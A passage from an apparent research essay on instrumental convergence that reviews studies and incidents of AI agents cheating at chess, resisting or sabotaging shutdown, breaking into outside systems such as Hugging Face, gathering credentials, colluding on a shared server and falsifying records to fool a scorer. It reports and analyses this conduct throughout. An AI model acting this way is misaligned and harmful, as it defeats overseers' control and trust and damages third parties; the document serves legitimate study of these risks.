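A general game player could use the same division of labour. A language model would turn a rulebook into code that lists the legal moves and computes the next position, and Monte Carlo tree search would use that code to choose moves. Nobody would have to translate the rules into GDL, and ordinary code should run much faster than GDL.

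In both planning experiments, people still supplied the domain file, which fixed the possible actions. If a language model wrote that file too, from a description of a house and a robot, it might include the robot's off switch simply because robots usually have one. The planner could then use the switch, although no person had decided to include it.

### Palisade's chess experiment

In early 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player or any of the models. The models entered their moves by typing commands on the computer that ran the game (Fortune, 2025). They also had access to the folders containing the game, the engine and the saved positions (Clark, *Import AI 401*, 2025). The researchers could read the scratchpad the models used for their reasoning.

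TIME, which saw the study before publication, reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek-R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered only when the researchers hinted at it. Two newer reasoning models from OpenAI, o1 and o3-mini, didn't interfere.

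o1-preview interfered with the games by changing the stored position of the pieces, replacing its opponent, or getting its moves from a second copy of Stockfish. In one game it was losing, it wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" and then gave itself a winning position, which made Stockfish resign.

Using a second copy of Stockfish is a small example of acquiring a resource because it serves a goal. CadiaPlayer had no move that could do this, but o1-preview could get expert help with one command. The resource was still very modest, since it was already on the same computer and was useful only for winning that game.

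The percentages are approximate. In preliminary tests, o1-preview interfered more often, but Palisade left those results out after the rate dropped. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME that companies often adjust their models without announcing it. DeepSeek's service was so overloaded during the study that R1 had less time to think than o1-preview.

### How much depends on the wording

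Critics of the experiment objected that Palisade had practically invited the models to interfere. In its instructions, Palisade encouraged the models to look around the computer before playing, and did not mention a tournament or put any file off limits. A programmer who wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position might edit the board in the same way without cheating anyone.

This is a good reason not to call the models dishonest, but it doesn't explain why five of the seven models left the game alone under the same instructions. The result still matters, since people often give agents vague instructions and access to their files. Palisade later found that o3, a newer OpenAI model, interfered more often than o1-preview and still did so without the advice to look around.

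Other experiments confirm that wording has a large effect. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) described a lost game of tic-tac-toe to three reasoning models, listed some files they could edit, and asked what they would do. Without extra instructions, they always chose a legal move. When told that they always find a creative way to win, they chose to edit a file in 63% to 81% of their answers, depending on the model. When told never to consider a move that would lose, all three quit the game more than half the time. Fluxplayer, by contrast, tried to keep a game going until it had won, so a slightly different goal can reverse what looks like a drive to survive.

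Malmqvist's models only described what they would do, but similar effects appear in real environments. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a chess test that had originally asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. When they changed one sentence so that the task was to show chess ability against other players, the models cheated much less often.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Forbidding the shortcuts made their use less common but did not stop it. In one version, the researchers told the models that their existence depended on winning and that they would be replaced if they failed. This threat made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less, although an agent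 that valued its own survival should have cheated more. The models may not have believed the threat.

### When there is a legitimate way to win

Palisade gave its models no realistic way to win fairly. Gerson and Aditya adapted the set-up to add one. Their agents played chess or a larger version of tic-tac-toe against a strong program. They gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. The agents could also buy hints. Each hint gave the best next move, and the researchers varied its price.

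GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought hints when each took few points, and interfered more as the deduction grew. When a hint took 11 points, an agent that bought one would finish with −1 even if it won, no better than a loss, and the three models almost never bought one. GPT-5 interfered the least and Gemini 3 Pro the most. In tic-tac-toe, o3 and GPT-5 also interfered more after losing a practice game. Only telling o3 that it had lost a practice game had little effect.

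Buying hints is odd behaviour for a system that cares only about points. Interfering uses up no points and its only drawback is that it might fail, so such a system should nearly always prefer it to a hint. Something made the system less willing to interfere, perhaps a reluctance to cheat, though Gerson and Aditya did not establish what. This supports Thorstad's argument that an agent can choose not to use a useful means because it has other values. But whatever it was, its effect was weak, since a few points were enough to overcome it.

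### Chess and Go with current models

CheatBench provides more recent figures. Its agents play chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, and a settings file shows how to reach a game engine. The instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, so asking the engine for moves counts as cheating. The overall score averages the result for these games with results for nine other kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and programming.

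| Model | Cheating in chess and Go (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 78 |

All nine models accept almost any request, yet their cheating rates in the board games range from 0 to 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accepting goals makes an agent cheat. However, a low cheating rate in chess is weak evidence of general honesty. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but always cheated in the writing task, where it could read another candidate's story.

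The software that connects a model to the computer also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 50% of its board games when it ran in its developer's software and in 94% when it ran in a general-purpose alternative.

### The chess engine and the agent

Stockfish and o1-preview can both be given the goal of winning a chess game. Stockfish searches over board positions and legal moves. If someone connected it to Palisade's command line, it would still only play chess, because its search doesn't include typing commands. In training, o1-preview learned about chess and also about files, programs and the commands that change them. It could therefore treat the game as a program running on a computer, and Palisade's set-up carried out the commands it typed.

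Without access to the command line, the same knowledge does little to help a model interfere with the game. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play chess by submitting moves, and the software rejects illegal moves and prompts for another, so a model could not cheat by deliberately moving a piece to an illegal square. The best Gemini model needs fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly need more than five.

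The parcel robot also needs knowledge and access to cover its power switch, but once it has both, its planner covers the switch whenever the delivery requires it. By contrast, o1-preview didn't try to interfere in 63% of its trials against Stockfish, even though interfering was practically its only way to win.

### Differences that the experiment does not control

Palisade did not design its experiment to compare agents with chess engines, and the results can't show how much of the contrast is due to access. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that, unlike conventional engines, language models are not designed around a search through possible moves. The goals also differ slightly. Stockfish's code defines winning by the rules of chess, but the English word "win" doesn't specify whether an edited board counts, so o1-preview had to interpret its goal as well as pursue it.

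Training is probably the most important difference. All seven of Palisade's models could reach the files, but only two tried to interfere without a hint, so access alone can't explain the interference. Ladish suspects reinforcement learning, and told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless".

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on four pairs of open models, each pair made up of a version from before this kind of training and one from after. They used eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want, such as inventing a summary of an article when the file was empty. The later version did this more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% for DeepSeek, whose R1 was one of the two models that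 interfered in Palisade's experiment.

None of the eight situations involved chess, and part of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Reinforcement learning alone can't be enough to cause cheating, since o1 and o3-mini were also trained with it and didn't cheat in Palisade's game. OpenAI may have trained those two models to avoid cheating in general, or only in set-ups like this one.

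A cleaner experiment would use one model and one set of instructions, and vary only what the model could access. A model limited to legal moves could not interfere. Giving command-line access to versions of the model from different stages of training would be more informative, because it would show when interference begins.

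## Shutdown and resource tests on language-model agents

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with almost any goal would try to stay in operation and gather resources. This is a broader claim than that an agent will edit a chessboard to win one game. Since 2025, researchers have looked for these subgoals directly, often by giving a language model an ordinary task and then announcing a shutdown.

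### InstrumentalEval

InstrumentalEval (2025) is a set of 76 written scenarios that tempt a model to pursue instrumental subgoals. They cover avoiding shutdown, avoiding monitoring, self-replication, deception, and hacking to gain extra privileges on a computer. The hacking scenarios come closest to testing resource acquisition. The model writes an answer to each scenario, and a second language model judges whether the answer proposes or endorses a strategy for pursuing such a subgoal.

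*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) ran the scenarios on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, and added one of two short endings to every prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, self-replication and resisting shutdown, among other things. The table shows the percentage of usable answers that the judge counted as pursuing a convergent subgoal.

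| Qwen3 model | Encouraging ending | Forbidding ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 |

The labels 4B and 30B give a model's size in billions of parameters. Base models have learned only to continue text. Developers train Instruct models further to follow instructions, and the Thinking models are reasoning models, like o1-preview.

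Neither column shows what a model does when it gets only the task, because one ending strongly encourages the behaviour and the other forbids it. The results are better evidence of how far a user can push these models in either direction. Hoscilowicz points out that this is both useful and risky in models anyone can download, since a malicious user can add the encouraging ending as easily as a careful one can add the other. Under the forbidding ending, the larger Instruct model did better than the smaller one by only about one answer.

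The models also only described what they would do, and a judge reading an answer can't easily tell why the model gave it. In a scenario from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and may disrupt it. If the model proposes to remove them from the guest list, it may have worked out that controlling the list serves its goal, or it may have written what a partisan organiser would write.

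### Palisade's shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test by Palisade, the group behind the chess experiment. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

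The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models to comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

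Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, since the researchers told the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also doubts that the results are much evidence about catastrophe. The tests used a single harmless task, and most of the resistance to shutdown after clearer instructions came from one model. An agent that resists shutdown during a maths test might not resist while its actions were destroying humanity, because a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals it could have.

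These are good reasons not to extrapolate far. But Thorstad is too generous in suggesting that most of the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. Two of those twelve resisted nearly every time unless told not to, and many people who use agents won't think to mention shutdown.

### DeepMind's re-examination

For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt Palisade's experiment and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, which would shut it down. Anything else counted as non-compliance, including trying to submit its answers early, so the figures can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

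| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, with a reminder of how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| No advance word, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

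The team also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and found full compliance over 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning helps to explain the 84%. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning had included a need to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. The reasoning also often included a suspicion that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. This suspicion appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number with one.

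DeepMind's team concluded that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive. The team didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Nor did it claim that its wording would work everywhere, and when it tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own set-up, they worked less well than the team's version.

This explanation is closer to instrumental convergence than it sounds. Gemini usually failed to comply when the shutdown threatened the task, and always complied when the task was over. The household robot's planner behaves similarly, disabling the switch only for goals that take longer than the power lasts. Confusion about priorities explains why Gemini put the task ahead of the shutdown, but the task was still its reason to avoid being interrupted.

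One reader objected in the comments, roughly, that the models had inferred that staying on was useful but gave more weight to explicit instructions once they got them. On his view, users can forbid one unwanted subgoal in a prompt but can't list them all, and training on longer tasks may strengthen the reasoning that produces them. A member of the DeepMind team answered by separating two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would interfere with the current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow kind, together with instruction following, fully explained the results. The reader replied that he had been worried about the narrow kind all along, since a model could repeat the same reasoning for one task after another.

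In Omohundro's original argument, the chess robot does not need a general desire to exist in order to resist shutdown. But whether an agent has that desire matters in practice. If an agent resists shutdown only to finish its current task, its owner can safely interrupt it between tasks or put shutdown first in its instructions. Neither measure would be reliable against an agent that wants to keep existing whatever its task.

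### The Stuttgart and Oxford study

In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), listed on Hagendorff's University of Stuttgart page, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff studied a situation where the agent had no such task to protect. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report based on the German tabloid Bild, the researchers told agents to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary, but the agents tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases.

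*KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026) gives the most detailed account, but it appeared in ZUERST!, a partisan German magazine that is a weak source for research. It reports that the agents had no task that the shutdown would have endangered. Interference was more common with more agents and with more permanent shutdowns. It was less common when the researchers presented the shutdown as routine or explicitly prohibited interference, though the prohibition didn't eliminate it. The headline of a Stuttgarter Zeitung interview, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), refers to the agents' own shutdown, but the other two reports describe a partner's. The interview's introduction also changes the 38% figure to a share of agents. ZUERST! gives it as a share of test runs, which is different because the same model can interfere in one run and comply in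 the next.

This behaviour is clearly undesired. An agent put in charge of switching off another is no use as a safeguard if it makes exceptions more than a third of the time.

Instrumental convergence does not straightforwardly explain this interference, though. That thesis predicts that an agent will interfere with a shutdown because doing so serves its goal. The only goal these agents are known to have had was to supervise the partner and switch it off when necessary, and interfering worked against that goal. A planner with the same instruction would have returned the shortest plan for switching the partner off.

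The interference could still have served a goal. Perhaps training had given the agents an aversion to harm, and they counted a permanent shutdown as harm. AOinform reports that some of them gave ethical reasons, and that one compared shutting down the other system to killing if doing so destroyed its memory or identity. But the agent would then value its partner's survival for its own sake, as the agent in the maze came to value keys, and not as a means to whatever goal a user might type in.

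*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions. GPT-4o chose to preserve itself 1% of the time when the scenario mentioned no other model, and 43% of the time when it mentioned one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. However, the paper classes some of the models as fully compliant.

### Imitation, habit or reasoning

All these results have two main interpretations. The models may reason that they need more time to reach the goal and that shutdown would take that time away, so they avoid it. Or they may be repeating patterns from their training, either by imitating what people and fictional machines do when threatened or from a habit of continuing whatever they have started.

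DeepMind's experiment provides the best evidence that interference with shutdown comes from reasoning about the task. The interference disappeared when the task was complete, and Gemini wrote that it was trying to finish. Telling Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it made no difference in 1,000 runs, though it should have made some if Gemini had been acting out a story about a machine that fears death.

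The Stuttgart and Oxford results support the imitation explanation, since no task was at stake and whether the shutdown was permanent affected the models' behaviour. According to ZUERST!, the researchers regard the behaviour as learned patterns and not as a sign of consciousness. The effect of mentioning another model also fits this explanation, because a companion makes the scenario more like a human story about loyalty without making staying on more useful for an unrelated task.

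University of California researchers who studied models protecting other models offered a similar explanation, suggesting that models may reproduce a human instinct to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute was sceptical and thought it more robust to say that the models are "just doing weird things" and to try to understand them better (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026).

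The Qwen3 Base models provide a little more evidence for imitation. They were not trained as assistants, yet about a quarter of their answers proposed or endorsed convergent strategies even when the prompt forbade them. They may have been continuing the kind of text that the scenario resembled. But they are also bad at following prohibitions, so the evidence is weak.

Each reading is probably right about different experiments. An agent can use reasoning to avoid a shutdown during a maths test, but draw on ideas about murder from its training data when its partner faces deletion. Reasoning is harder to distinguish from a habit of finishing tasks, because DeepMind's control removed both the reason to interfere and the unfinished task.

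### What a proper test needs

A test of instrumental convergence should meet three requirements:

1. It should use many different goals. The thesis is about what most goals have in common, and a list of maths problems is a single goal.
2. It should include a condition in which the interruption does not hinder the goal. If the agent interferes just as often there, usefulness to the goal can't be the explanation.
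3. It should leave no doubt about whether the agent may interfere. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only a product of the set-up.

For the second requirement, the task should ideally still be unfinished. Suppose an agent is renaming 1,000 files when someone announces a shutdown. In one version, the agent loses all its work, and in the other, the computer saves the work and restarts the agent a minute later. An agent that reasons from its goal has a good reason to interfere only in the first version. An agent with a habit of finishing what it starts, or of resisting shutdown, might interfere in both.

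The third requirement can defeat the test, because if clear instructions reduce interference to zero in every condition, researchers can't tell whether usefulness made a difference. They therefore need a model that sometimes interferes despite clear instructions, as Grok 4 did, and should keep the wording fixed while varying how much the shutdown would hinder the model's goal.

| Study | Many goals | Interruption that doesn't hinder the goal | Clear instructions |
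|---|---|---|---|
| InstrumentalEval, as Hoscilowicz ran it | 76 scenarios | no | in the forbidding version |
| Palisade | one kind of task | no | in some versions |
| Google DeepMind | one kind of task | yes, after the task | yes |
| Stuttgart and Oxford | no task at risk | yes, but with nothing to compare it with | in one version |
| *Instrumental Choices* | seven tasks | partly, by varying usefulness | in some versions |

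None of these studies fully meets all three requirements. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest. It presents a benchmark in which agents work in a computer terminal on seven realistic, low-stakes tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Eight variants change factors such as how clear the instructions are, whether the agent has permission to use the shortcut, how useful the shortcut is for the task, and whether the honest route is blocked.

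That last variation matters because earlier tests often left models with few acceptable ways to succeed. Lawfare describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which 16 models worked as e-mail agents for fictional companies, with harmless goals such as promoting American manufacturing. Nearly all of them would engage in serious misconduct to avoid replacement or shutdown, but the researchers had designed the situations so that success might require it.

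The behaviour was rare in the more ordinary situations of *Instrumental Choices*, though it appeared systematically in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9%, about twice what an even spread across tasks would give. If usefulness to the goal were enough to produce the behaviour, models with the same tasks and tools should have behaved more alike. Training evidently has a large effect on which models take a useful shortcut, as it did in the chess experiments.

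Some newer measurements ignore an agent's reasons for resisting shutdown. *SurvAIval* (November 2026) counts any action by which an agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, "whatever its reason". It adds a user who talks with the agent during the task, whereas earlier studies of agents mostly left the model alone after the first instruction. It reports that clearer instructions have at most a partial effect, which is less encouraging than DeepMind's 100%. The broad definition suits an owner who wants the agent to stop when told, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that imitates a frightened robot from one that has concluded it needs more time.

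## Security tests of 2026 in which agents entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Each agent broke in to pursue a narrow goal the company had assigned, but the company had not told it to break in. The shutdown tests, by contrast, used invented situations in which nobody outside the experiment could be harmed.

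### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves a successful break-in. Two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI had also blocked the agents' internet access and intended them to work separately.

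Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents could discuss them because they had found a way to leave messages on a server they all used for installing software. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. The agents also reached the internet through that server. On 10 July, one of them found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the next day agents got into its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half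 days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until 20 July.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read a paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had instead described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had tried to get the solutions.

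OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. A planner like LAMA would have considered the scorer only if someone had put it in the domain file. These agents took the scorer into account on their own, but their assumptions about it were wrong.

### What the agents wanted from the attack

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

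| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

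Two-thirds of the agents were interested in general-purpose access, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead collected access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group.

These agents had many different tasks but converged on the same intermediate aims. This is less surprising given that all the tasks belonged to one test and the agents thought the same scorer would grade them. Similarly, three of the household robot's goals required the same key because they were all behind one door.

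### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and had added a fourth by 9 September. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

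| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its surroundings were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | Explained most of them away as part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
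| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

Mythos 5 built a chain of subgoals much like the General Problem Solver's. It needed an account to publish the package, and an e-mail address to open the account. The e-mail providers it tried required a phone number, which cost money, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment companies. Then it found a free e-mail service that worked, and it went ahead without the money. Like Omohundro's bank-robbing chess robot, it sought money for a mundane reason, but it stopped looking once its plan no longer seemed to need money.

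Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. One of the systems leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated, but it later withdrew that judgment. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly attributed the evidence to real systems after only 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but didn't significantly change what it did. A line stating that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading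 the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing a task and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of these incidents and of others AI companies had recently disclosed, including the attack on Hugging Face. Of the tested models, Mythos 5 was the most likely to act against outside parties or leave its test environment.

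### Survival, lasting resources and concealment

These incidents show little sign that the agents were trying to survive. Several of OpenAI's agents risked their own runs to get information for the others. One with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but it agreed after the others pressed it and it reasoned that its own chances were "maybe already near zero". The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more budget, so its work could continue without it. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task before it broke into anything.

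Many of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because something outside ended their runs. METR saw no sign that the agents had expected this, so they probably had no chance to resist. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how they would respond to a shutdown.

There is stronger evidence that the agents acquired resources. OpenAI's agents kept control of an outside customer's computing environment and used it as a base for later attacks. They also used someone else's account to store data. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of these resources could remain available after the agent that obtained them stopped running, and could help other agents with different tasks. But OpenAI does not describe any agent planning to use them after the test or copying itself elsewhere to keep running.

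Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. However, when researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged this 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

OpenAI's agents tried to hide things. At least 20% of those METR studied showed clear interest in altering their own records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

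The distinction between fooling a scorer and fooling a person may offer little protection. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, points out that a person investigating the agents might rely on the same records as the scorer. Agents could therefore hide from people as a side effect of trying to pass a test, much as the softbot might delete a thesis while trying to free disk space.

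### How much was the set-up, the hacking goal or the model?

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened without the misconfiguration that left its tests less isolated than intended. But internet access alone doesn't make a model attack anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

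OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through a barrier to get online, but the company made this easier. It ran the test without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and although staff noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, they did not recognise how serious this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

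The hacking goal also contributed, because an agent that has to break into one computer is already looking for ways to break into computers. Both companies had also switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but OpenAI's training records give some reason to doubt that. One agent had to recreate a software package, a task that didn't call for hacking. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original package and submitted the copy.

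Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. Another agent hesitated over the harm it might do, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO", although the second agent was also being tested and had no authority to give permission.

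Changing the model or its instructions also changed the behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A reminder to stay within its task stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when given just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in ExploitGym. The hacking goal alone therefore doesn't explain the break-ins, but better instructions are a fragile defence if their effect weakens within three steps.

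### Did instrumental convergence predict this?

Scott Alexander thought the attack was a textbook case of what people had warned about. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the August investigations, he compared it to the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world into them. In both cases, the AI does what it was told. He thought this happened because companies reward models for succeeding at tasks, which teaches them to want success at the task in front of them and the capabilities that help them succeed in general. He also cited the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as in this case, and a rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

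The economist Joshua Gans had doubted the paperclip story, but after reading the METR and Redwood analysis he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the evidence he had been waiting for had arrived. Responding to the general alarm, Higgins wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that the agents had not been properly restricted and had followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins is right about the poor safeguards, but following a logical path can still be cheating, and many of the agents recognised that they were cheating.

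Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that the theory may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Even on the best reading Arepo can find, the theory predicts AI behaviour poorly.

Bostrom's list of five convergent aims is specific enough to compare with what OpenAI's agents did:

| Aim on Bostrom's list | In the Hugging Face incident |
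|---|---|
| More resources | Yes: passwords, computers and access |
| Better technology | Yes: the agents built and shared tools |
| Cognitive enhancement | Partly: they pooled knowledge and computing power |
| Self-preservation | Mostly no: some gave up their own runs |
| Keeping final goals unchanged | No: they took on goals from one another |

A defender of the thesis can explain the fourth row by arguing that staying in operation is useful only to an agent that can still succeed. Many of the agents that gave up their runs expected the scorer to fail them anyway. This is a fair reading of Bostrom, who made these aims depend on the agent's situation. But it also supports Arepo's argument, because a thesis that fits both staying in operation and giving up a run predicts little until someone specifies the situation in advance.

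The difference in the last row is harder to dismiss. Omohundro's chess robot resists any change to its goal, whereas these agents let strangers on a message board redirect them. OpenAI lists this as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident, along with cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. It suspects that the communication began as a habit from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

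The account in Taylor's *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) fits this better. Training can leave a model with a tendency to seek power that isn't a means to any goal, and a model that is good at hacking but bad at judging whether hacking helps could do serious damage in pursuit of a hopeless plan. OpenAI's records give this some support, because agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs behind the main model, and training rewarded them for it. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a reason connected to their task, though it rested on a mistake about the scorer. Both the tendency and this reasoning favored the attack, so the incident can't show which mattered more.

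## Which differences between the systems explain the results

| System | Form of the goal | What its model covers | Does the model include the system and its off switch? | What it can act on | How long it keeps a goal | Common subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Objects and operators that a programmer describes | One puzzle | Neither | Symbols in memory | One problem | Only steps within the puzzle |
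| LAMA | A set of facts in PDDL | Whatever the domain file lists | Only if someone adds them | Nothing; it returns a plan | One search | Landmarks that several goals share |
| Unix softbot | A form, translated into logic | Commands, files, people's addresses | Apparently neither | A real computer and the internet | One request | Finding facts that many requests need |
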